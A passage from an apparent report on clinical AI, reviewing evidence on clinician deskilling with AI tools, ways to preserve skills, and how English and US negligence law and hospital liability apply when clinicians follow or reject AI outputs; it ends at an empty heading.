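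This null result contradicts the Polish finding less than it seems to. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The confidence interval for this group also includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced endoscopists had on average 17 more months of practice by the third phase than in the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues add that the Norwegians had stopped using AI when they did the last examinations, whereas the Poles were still using it on other days. Both studies would therefore fit a loss of skill that disappears once endoscopists stop using AI altogether.

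*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Across 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who had been good at the start got better. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. The endoscopists could also have improved over three years for other reasons. The matching was imperfect too, since the group without AI had 31 invasive cancers and the group with AI had 16. *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients.

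The Polish study found a loss that has several other possible explanations, and two later studies found no loss. The Polish result is a good reason to keep looking for skill loss among experienced endoscopists, but nobody has established that it happens.

There is even less evidence about radiologists and pathologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. The search missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it may have missed others, but a large body of work in radiology or pathology would be hard to miss. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), clinicians who used an AI planning tool described getting worse at planning and checking by hand. A physicist told the researchers, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." These are self-reports,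 and the physicist's remark is as much about confidence as skill.

Worry about losing skills is far more common than measured loss. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about potential skill loss, particularly those with ten years or less in practice. Their concern isn't evidence that they have lost skills or know a colleague who has. Few of them used AI to assist diagnosis, so for most the concern must be about the future, about trainees or about other kinds of work. The concern is also older than current AI. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, clinicians interviewed about computerised heart tracings feared that junior doctors would "stop practising interpretation".

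### Trainees who learn with AI

AI can teach trainees as well as take work away from them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the independent work of six endoscopists after training with or without AI. Across 6,000 patients, those who had trained with AI had a detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6) and took 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the camera. Six endoscopists are too few to tell whether training with AI taught them to look more thoroughly or they were more thorough from the start.

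Studies of learning medical imaging with AI give mixed results. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, medical students who trained with AI on 100 cases got better at finding hip fractures, but students who trained with it on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial of breast ultrasound with 12 radiology residents in three groups. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, first-year residents who studied with AI also did better in an exam soon afterwards, and those who also had a teacher's guidance did best.

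These results show that a short course with AI can work, but not whether someone who has had AI throughout their training can manage without it. That is the main question about never-skilling, and it will take years to answer.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 medical students and found that misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. This is some evidence for mis-skilling, although accepting a bad explanation once doesn't mean carrying the mistake into later work.

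### Ways to keep a skill

Researchers and regulators have proposed several remedies. The studies above indirectly support some of them, but none of those studies tested whether a remedy preserves a clinician's skill over the years.

#### Judging first

Forming a view before opening the AI result did little to stop radiologists in Milan from following the AI's wrong ratings. It is still useful as practice, because a clinician who always judges first does the whole task unaided on every case. The danger is that clinicians may put less effort into the first look when they know AI support will follow. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected significantly less when they expected AI support.

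A hospital can discourage this by having the software record the clinician's finding before it shows the AI's. The hospital also gets a continuous record of how well its staff do on their own, and no patient has to go without the tool. This is probably the best remedy for clinicians who read images. It takes more time with a chatbot or a risk score, and it can't work in a colonoscopy, because the AI marks the image while the endoscopist is looking.

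#### Sessions without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. In another letter to the same journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov want such sessions for trainees in particular.

In the Polish study, endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, far more than any hospital would schedule for practice. If their detection rate fell because they lost skill, working unaided was not enough to prevent it. Perhaps they also needed to find out what they had missed, which routine work seldom reveals.

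Switching off a useful tool can also harm patients. In the MASAI trial, radiologists detected a larger share of breast cancers with AI than without it. During practice sessions, a screening service should therefore still run the AI but hide its findings until the radiologist has read the mammogram, then show them before the woman gets her result.

#### Simulation and downtime drills

Stored cases with known answers provide the missing feedback. A department can choose cases of rare diseases, or films its own tool got wrong, and tell the radiologist the answer straight away. This is also the obvious way to correct a radiologist who has learned the tool's mistakes. The contrast between 100 hip X-rays and 15 chest X-rays suggests that a handful of cases a year won't achieve much, although the tasks and tools also differed.

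In a downtime drill, a department switches the tool off for a planned hour or shift. This tests both whether staff can still do the work without the tool and whether there are enough of them to finish it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI cut the reading workload in the MASAI trial by 44%. If a screening service reduced its staff in proportion, each remaining reader would have about 1.8 times as much to read when the tool failed. The drill should therefore measure patients' waiting times as well as staff accuracy.

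#### Testing without assistance

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, an individual endoscopist would need about 820 examinations without AI before the change and another 820 after it, which would take more than five years at 300 a year. Testing on stored cases is quicker because every case can contain something to find. Two tests, each including about 80 films with tumours, would be enough to detect a radiologist's fall from finding 80% of the tumours to finding 60%. A department can detect smaller falls by pooling its staff's results, but it won't know whose skill has declined.

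For students, *AI In Dental Education* places the responsibility on the programme. It defines a never-skilled graduate as someone who completes training without acquiring a clinician's knowledge and independent reasoning, because AI repeatedly did the thinking. An exam without AI at each stage would identify these students. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws on aviation, goes further and suggests restricting trainees' access to AI tools until they have basic clinical competence, then monitoring their skills over time. Restricting access is sensible for the core skills of a profession, but it would be a mistake to apply it to everything, since the Norwegian trial found that inexperienced endoscopists were the ones who detected more with AI.

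Supervisors can also test a trainee's reasoning case by case. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a method for this called DEFT-AI, from a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The supervisor takes the trainee through the diagnosis, the evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on using AI.

In February 2026 five UK regulators, the Health and Care Professions Council, the General Osteopathic Council, the General Optical Council, the General Pharmaceutical Council and the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, published a joint statement on AI in education and training. The regulators of doctors and nurses were not among them. The statement's principles cover academic integrity, accountability, AI literacy for staff and learners, and preparing learners to use AI appropriately at work (HCPC, 2026). An education provider could read the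 principle on academic integrity as a reason to hold exams without AI, but the announcement mentions no requirement for students to show what they can do unaided.

### Which skills may lapse

Medicine has given up skills before without leaving patients worse off, such as tasting urine to detect diabetes. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that much of what looks like deskilling is "skill reallocation", which they compare with the effects of calculators and autopilot. An endoscopist who can rely on AI to spot growths might pay less attention to each frame and more to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) recalls that in the 1960s people feared calculators would ruin pupils' mathematics, but schools adapted and kept the core skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts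 the few findings of deskilling from AI with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

This argument is right about many skills, but it depends on a reliable tool and a fallback. A calculator gives the right answer almost every time, and a rough estimate exposes most typing errors. An X-ray tool with 90% sensitivity misses one tumour in ten, and a wrong "clear" result looks the same as a correct one. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* also warns that AI is moving into judgement and interpretation, which people still did themselves when they used calculators. Van de Sande and colleagues themselves accept that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities staff need when automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

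A hospital could therefore let a skill lapse if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Is the tool reliable on this hospital's own patients?
2. Can staff tell that it has failed without using the skill?
3. If it fails, can someone or something else do the task before the patient comes to harm?

The answers vary between hospitals, but these are plausible ones:

| Skill | Reliable tool? | Failure noticeable? | Fallback in time? | Decision |
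|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting blood cells by hand | Yes | Usually, from control samples | Yes, a second machine | Most staff can let it lapse |
| Reading a chest X-ray | Depends on the tool | No | For routine films only | Keep |
| Finding adenomas | Depends on the tool | No | No, the examination is under way | Keep |
| Recognising a deteriorating patient | Depends on the tool | Not reliably | No | Keep |

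A tool that works 99.5% of the time is still unavailable for about 44 hours a year. An outage of that length delays a routine screening mammogram by a day or two, but it can cover the whole period in which treatment would have helped a patient with suspected sepsis.

The answers also determine who has to keep the skill. If only the third answer is no, a few people can keep it for everyone, as long as one of them is always on duty and they all get enough cases to stay good at it. If the second answer is no, everyone who signs the tool's outputs needs the skill, because nobody else can notice the failure. For example, a radiologist who signs off "clear" films is the only person who can notice when the tool is wrong about one of them.

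## How the law judges a clinician who followed or rejected AI

A patient who sues over a missed tumour is claiming negligence, and does not have to show that the radiologist trusted the AI software too much. The software matters only where it affects something the patient has to prove.

### What the patient has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts: duty, breach, causation and loss. Duty is rarely in dispute, because a radiologist who reads a patient's film owes that patient a duty of care even if they never meet. Breach means the reading fell below the standard of care. Causation means the breach, and not just the disease, made the patient worse off. Loss is the harm that money can compensate, such as pain, extra treatment or missed earnings. The patient has to prove all four parts on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not.

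Patients who sue over a late cancer diagnosis often struggle to prove causation. In the English case of Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor mistook a man's lymphoma for a harmless lump, and the nine-month delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim for the lost chance because a cure was unlikely even before the delay. If his chance had fallen from 60% to 40%, he could have won. Many US states do compensate patients for the lost chance itself.

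### Bolam and Bolitho

English courts use two tests to decide whether a clinician breached the standard of care. The first comes from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), in which a man broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had not given him a relaxant drug. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the same field would accept the practice as proper, even if others would not. The second test, from Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), requires that body of opinion to withstand logical analysis, so a judge can reject a common practice that has no logical basis.

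If the radiologist looked properly at the film of the patient with the cough and thought it was normal, they have a defence as long as a responsible body of radiologists would have read it the same way. The tool's "clear" result does not count towards that body of opinion. NHS Resolution compares an AI result to any other test result, which the clinician should check before making a decision.

Suppose the radiologist signed the report without looking at the film, as everyone in the department did when the tool had cleared one. Colleagues could testify that this was normal practice, but the judge would still ask whether it was logical. In the low-risk group from the earlier table, the tool misses a tumour in one of every 892 films it clears, and a hospital might be able to defend not looking if the tool had approval for that use. In the high-risk clinic the figure is one in 37, and it is hard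 to imagine a logical defence.

Since Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1986), English courts have held junior doctors to the standard of the post they fill, however inexperienced they are, though a junior usually meets that standard by asking a senior colleague to check their work. A trainee who never learned to read films without software could not use that as a defence, and asking the software probably would not count as asking a senior colleague.

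### The Legal Statement of July 2026

NHS Resolution says case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment delivered with AI. The most authoritative guidance is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), the Legal Statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out that the statement does not bind judges, but the taskforce says English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

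The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Statement concludes that existing law can deal with most harm from AI. Courts will hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done, and the answer will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A court would therefore compare a nurse who acted on a sepsis alert with other competent nurses, and would not expect the nurse to have a data scientist's knowledge.

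#### Using a tool badly

A patient can argue that a clinician who did not understand a tool well enough could not have used it with reasonable care. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that the Statement expects professionals to be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how their AI works. This is closer to the New Zealand council's rule on knowing a tool's purpose and limits than to the FSMB's demand that physicians know its design and training data. Ignorance alone does not lose a case, because a radiologist who reads every film carefully has probably harmed nobody by not reading the tool's manual.

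The Statement also calls for due diligence before a professional uses a system, particularly a new one or one from an untested provider. In a hospital this is mostly the employer's job, but a GP who signs up for a chatbot independently has to do it themselves.

The Statement's firmest position is that a professional who does not oversee a system's outputs is "likely to be found negligent". Oversight may include looking for errors and biases. For an ambient scribe, it must at least mean reading the draft before signing it. If nobody can trace how a system reached a sepsis score, oversight presumably means comparing the score with the patient's condition.

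#### Not using a tool at all

A professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives one of the Statement's examples, a radiologist who does not use a reasonably priced, available system that is extremely effective at identifying tumours.

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the draft, called the radiologist example "overly simplistic". The association speaks for injured claimants, so it has no obvious motive to play down clinicians' liability. It argued that failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent. The association expects a tool to become the required standard only after large studies show a benefit and clinical guidelines and authorities such as the royal colleges recommend it.

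Breast screening may be an early case where working without AI becomes a breach of duty, because the large MASAI trial has already shown a clear benefit. Until then, the Bolam test protects radiologists whether or not they use AI, as long as a responsible body of the profession supports their choice. Radiologists who work without AI lose that protection when no responsible body would still support doing so, or when a judge finds their reasons illogical. But a radiologist cannot use a tool that the hospital has not bought, so in the NHS such a claim would often be about the trust's decision not to buy it.

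### Proving what proper use would have produced

A patient who proves that the hospital should have used the X-ray tool must still prove that the tool would probably have flagged their tumour. The tool's 90% sensitivity may not be enough to prove this, because it is an average for all tumours, and a tumour that a radiologist missed is likely to be harder than average for the tool too. In the comparison of two versions of a mammography tool, even the newer version gave its highest score to only about 45% of the cancers found between screenings. A patient whose best evidence was a figure like that would lose, because it is below 50%.

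It would be much better to run the tool on the patient's own film. Mills & Reeve reports that the Statement envisages experts doing such experiments, including reviewing the prompts and testing different scenarios. This should work well for an image reader if the hospital still has the film and the same version of the software. A chatbot may answer differently each time, so an expert might ask the original question 20 times and find the right diagnosis in 14 of the answers. That could persuade a judge, but only if the same model is still available and somebody kept the question.

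The patient's claim can also fail because of what the clinician would have done next, as happened in Bolitho. A doctor negligently failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, but she said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The court had to decide whether leaving him without a tube would also have been negligent. The experts disagreed, and the claim failed. A radiologist could similarly say they would have dismissed the flag as a nipple shadow. If the judge believed this, the patient would have to show that no responsible radiologist would have dismissed it.

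The taskforce thinks these difficulties are no more severe than in cases without AI, and that courts can relax the usual rules where necessary. In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), scientists could not determine which of several exposures to asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, so the House of Lords accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk. Courts can also hold a defendant liable for a material contribution to the damage. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why either approach could not apply to AI.

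Courts have mostly confined the Fairchild rule to asbestos cancers, so patients may not be able to rely on it. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warns that the uncertainty makes such cases very risky for law firms, so injured people may struggle to find a lawyer. Law Gazette reports that the Statement accepts that "liability gaps" may emerge over causation. A gap already seems likely where a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output, because the clinician is then not in breach and the patient would have to pursue the developer or supplier instead.

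### How the NHS defends and pays claims

NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the NHS organisation that treated them far more often than the company that made the AI. It lists three likely areas of dispute:

1. Did the clinician rely on the AI appropriately, or fail to apply their own judgement?
2. Did they follow the guidance, training and regulatory approval for the tool?
3. Did anyone disregard its known limitations or problems with its performance?

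The radiologist who knew the tool performed poorly behind the collarbone, but accepted its "clear" result without looking there, would do badly on at least the first and third questions.

The guidance also explains which uses NHS Resolution's schemes indemnify, meaning that the scheme rather than the clinician pays:

| Use of AI | Does the indemnity apply? |
|---|---|
| Care of NHS patients with an approved tool | Yes |
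| A research or pilot project that involves the care of the trust's NHS patients | Yes |
| The same project with private patients | Only if the treatment earns income for the trust, not just the clinician |
| Care of NHS patients, as part of the clinician's job, with a tool the trust has not approved | Yes |
| Defence against criminal charges of gross negligence after a wilful departure from procedure | No |

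The fourth row matters most to patients. If a hospital doctor secretly consults a chatbot and harms someone, the patient can still receive compensation.

### The American grid

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyzes eight situations under US law. They vary by whether the AI recommends standard or nonstandard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the physician follows it.

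| The AI's advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for the patient | No injury | **Injury and liability** |
| Standard care, wrong for the patient | Injury, no liability | No injury |
| Nonstandard care, right for the patient | No injury | Injury, no liability |
| Nonstandard care, wrong for the patient | **Injury and liability** | No injury |

In both situations that lead to liability, the physician departed from standard care and the patient was harmed. The AI does not affect liability, because a physician who gave the same treatment without it would be equally liable.

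A safe strategy for physicians is therefore to follow standard advice and reject the rest, since they know whether advice is standard even when they do not know whether it is right. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues concluded from this that the legally safest way to use AI is to confirm existing decisions. They saw this as a problem because AI is most valuable when it correctly recommends something unusual. In the grid, a physician who rejects such advice injures the patient but is not liable.

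Liability changes once following AI becomes part of the standard of care. A physician who follows unusual advice that proves wrong could then have a defence, and one who rejects unusual but correct advice could be liable. HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expected the defence to arrive well before the new liability. But the standard could also come to require only that physicians consult AI, in which case a physician who consulted it and rejected its advice could still defend the decision with good reasons.

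Sara Gerke's team asked 18 US and EU surgeons about liability in focus groups (Medical Economics, 2025). The surgeons did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

The standard could also expand to cover AI that patients use on their own. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that US malpractice law may require clinicians to ask patients about prescribing advice from chatbots. It cites a study in which ChatGPT said that the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid did not interact with the heart drug verapamil, although the combination is dangerous.

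### What mock jurors decide

The grid describes legal doctrine, but in an American trial a jury usually decides whether the physician acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors would judge a physician who used AI. They recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed comprehension and other checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used AI to recommend a dose of chemotherapy. Depending on the version, the AI advised the standard 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

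*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed experts whose opinions often decide German cases.

| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
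|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard advice, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard advice, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard advice, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints 60.07 for German physicians in the third row, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

All four groups rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it, as the grid predicts. But they did not give physicians the protection the grid predicts for rejecting nonstandard advice. In 2020, Americans rated a physician who kept to the standard dose against the AI's advice lower than one who accepted the unusual dose. The later samples rated the two decisions about equally.

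The penalty for rejecting standard advice rather than accepting it also shrank by more than half, from 1.90 points in the first American sample to 0.71 in the second. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly say that the pattern held, but a physician's lawyer should also care about the size of the effect.

#### Radiologists who missed what AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

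| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The AI's agreement gave the radiologist little protection unless participants also knew its error rate, but its disagreement considerably weakened the radiologist's defence. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. He reports that telling participants about the AI's errors also made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. The defence in a real case therefore needs the tool's predictive values.

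*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects how often people side with the patient. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct flag of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. The second figure is close to the 56% without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading the scan first without the tool may remove most of the added liability risk of rejecting a correct flag. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether this would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

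These experiments are biased because patients sue only after harm. Whenever the imaginary clinician rejected the AI, the AI turned out to be right. The many clinicians who correctly reject false flags never appear before a jury. The participants also judged alone from a short text, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate. Real American juries find for the doctor in most malpractice trials, so the differences between groups are more informative than the percentages. English judges hear clinical negligence cases without a jury and may react differently.

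### Whether clinicians are in a double bind

Many clinicians fear blame whether they follow AI or reject it. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Others worried about the legal risk when their assessment of a patient differs from the AI's.

*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a hospital in Shenzhen whose rules create a similar double bind. Clinicians are liable for any resulting harm if they override a correct AI recommendation or skip the mandatory verification. The override rule is harsher than the negligence law described here, because clinicians are liable for a wrong override even if it was reasonable. They therefore have a strong reason to verify the output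 and then follow it.

English and American law do not require clinicians to be right. Under Bolam, a clinician may lawfully follow or reject the same AI output if responsible professionals would support either choice. Even under the stricter American grid, a physician always has a legally safe choice. The fear that clinicians will be blamed whether they follow or reject AI is therefore legally exaggerated. It has more basis in the mock-juror studies, where physicians who received nonstandard advice had no clearly safer option.

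The best-supported worry is that the risk of liability pushes clinicians to agree with AI. If a radiologist wrongly rejects an AI flag, that flag will be part of the evidence against them, whereas following a false flag usually leads only to a needless scan. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests.

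The earlier example of a 92% accurate tool and an 80% accurate clinician shows how many extra scans this could lead to. Among 1,000 low-risk patients, 10 of whom have a tumour, the tool would flag about 65 films on which the clinician sees nothing. If the clinician ordered a CT scan for all 65 to be legally safe, about two scans would find a tumour and 63 would be unnecessary. That is a risk of about 3% per patient, too low for the patient in the earlier example, who wanted a scan only if the risk was above 5%. In the high-risk clinic, the same policy would find about 37 tumours in 88 scans, so the legally cautious choice would also be good for patients.

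A clinician can reduce the risk without following every flag. The experiments suggest that it helps to read the scan before seeing the AI's result and to have the AI's error rates available, and a clinician who can give reasons is in a stronger position under both Bolam and the Legal Statement. Following the AI is not always safest, despite the experimental results, because the Statement also warns about professionals who fail to oversee an output.

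### Court cases so far

Few judgments are available to test any of this. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI, which is one reason they relied on an experiment. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts. Most American malpractice claims settle privately, and those that go to trial can take years, so a claim about a tool a hospital bought in 2025 may not produce a judgment before 2030.

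*Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* uses judicial documents and expert appraisals to review 17 disputes over AI that diagnoses children. It attributes seven to defects in the algorithm and seven to how the hospital or doctor used it, and concludes that liability fell on the wrong party in 11. These figures may be unreliable, because the study classes only 12 of the disputes as misdiagnoses but gives a cause of misdiagnosis for all 17.

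The best-known lawsuits are mainly about companies. Two US patients had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 in which surgeons used Acclarent's TruDi, a navigation system with AI features. One patient says the system gave the surgeon inaccurate information about the instruments' position. Acclarent's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition over redacted parts of documents in the litigation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The court did not decide whether the system or anyone who used it was at fault.

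Another pending case involves a patient who consulted AI directly, without a clinician. Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* reports that Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, is suing OpenAI for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine. He says ChatGPT told him his dizzy spells were not dangerous, weeks before he went into hospital with a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

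## Dividing responsibility with hospitals and developers

It is fair to blame someone for harm only if they had some control over what happened and could have known the risk. A radiologist who missed a tumour that a second look would have revealed meets both conditions. But suppose the developer updated the X-ray tool overnight without telling anyone, and the new version was worse at finding tumours behind the collarbone. The radiologist could not have prevented the update or known about it. The developer could have tested the new version before releasing it, and the hospital could have noticed the change by monitoring the tool's results.

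### Blame without control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for making it work as specified and the operator for using it according to the manual. A learning machine follows rules it derived from data, which nobody wrote. Matthias concluded that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour well enough to deserve blame, so society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

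His argument is weaker for clinical tools than it first appears. Nobody can predict which tumour the X-ray tool will miss, but the developer can measure that it misses about one in ten, and the hospital can decide whether that is acceptable and what safeguards to add. People can be blamed for making those decisions badly. A gap remains when everyone has done their part properly and the tool still misses a patient's tumour. Nobody is at fault in that case, much as with a drug's rare side effect, but the question of who should pay remains.

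In practice, people often find someone to blame anyway. Elish, whose term "moral crumple zone" came up at the regulators' workshop, uses accidents to develop the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation, cut back the emergency cooling and took much of the blame. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

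Lawton, Morgan and colleagues made the legal version of this argument in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). A liability sink is a person who takes the legal blame for failures they had little power to prevent. When a clinician makes the final decision after a tool's recommendation, courts examine that decision, and a patient will usually find it easier to sue over it than over the design of the software.

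The term fits some clinicians better than others. An NHS radiologist faces the investigation and the damage to their reputation, but the trust normally pays the bill. Doctors in private practice and many American physicians are more exposed, because they depend on their own insurance or indemnity.

### The case for one answerable clinician

A serious argument for keeping the clinician answerable is that when a developer, a hospital, a supplier and a radiologist all share responsibility, each can refer the patient to the others. A patient with a growing tumour may not have the time or money to find out which of them is right. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, said in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that patients want AI to support clinicians rather than replace them, and want clear accountability if things go wrong. One priority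 that the Professional Standards Authority drew from its work with patients is that a qualified professional should verify every output.

A recent inquiry unconnected with AI gives this argument some support. Lady Justice Thirlwall investigated how the Countess of Chester Hospital responded to concerns about the deaths of babies. According to Mondaq's *Has The NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?*, she raised the concern in her report that parts of the NHS have become so intent on finding system failures that they are reluctant to hold individuals to account. But clinicians at the hospital had repeatedly raised concerns, and senior leaders had delayed acting on them. The inquiry therefore supports holding managers to account at least as strongly as it supports holding clinicians to account.

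A patient needs someone to explain the decision and someone to pay compensation, but one party need not do both. A radiologist can explain how they read the film, but not why the hospital bought the AI tool or why the developer changed it. The Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality*, a response to a government-backed review of AI regulation, argued that the biggest risk is poorly defined responsibility rather than shared responsibility. If the patient claims only from the hospital, which later recovers money from the developer, the patient doesn't have to work out how the two should split the cost.

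### What hospitals answer for

English law already comes close to this arrangement. A hospital is vicariously liable for its employees, so it must compensate patients harmed by an employee's negligence at work even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. It is not vicariously liable for the software, because only a legal person can commit a wrong for which an employer is vicariously liable.

The hospital also owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care. It can pay someone else to do the work but remains liable if they do it carelessly. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied this to AI in its Legal Statement of July 2026. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Deka Chambers, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example, in which an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool that turns out to be defective. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer.

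Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that, in the taskforce's view, a hospital is likely to be liable for harm caused by an AI tool even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool's use. The leading case is Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), in which a schoolgirl suffered a brain injury during a swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the council could be liable for the contractor's negligence, but this still required someone to have been negligent. If the developer took proper care and the tool missed a tumour that was hard to see, the hospital could argue that it was not liable because nobody had been negligent. No court has yet decided the point for AI.

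Hospitals can also be negligent in their own decisions, such as choosing an unsuitable tool, failing to test it on local patients or not monitoring it afterwards. In England, the safety standard DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health software to identify and manage its clinical risks, and a companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to control who may change the thresholds they use to monitor a tool. The threshold at which a tool flags a film matters even more, because a hospital that raises it to reduce false alarms will miss more tumours. The people who approved the change should answer for those misses.

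American hospitals are less often automatically liable for their doctors' negligence, because many of those doctors are independent contractors. But courts in many states hold hospitals directly liable for their own failures. In Thompson v Nason Hospital (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court listed four duties: to maintain safe facilities and equipment, to select competent physicians, to oversee those who treat patients, and to adopt and enforce adequate policies. An AI tool would presumably count as equipment, and a rule about checking its outputs as a policy.

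#### Recovering the money

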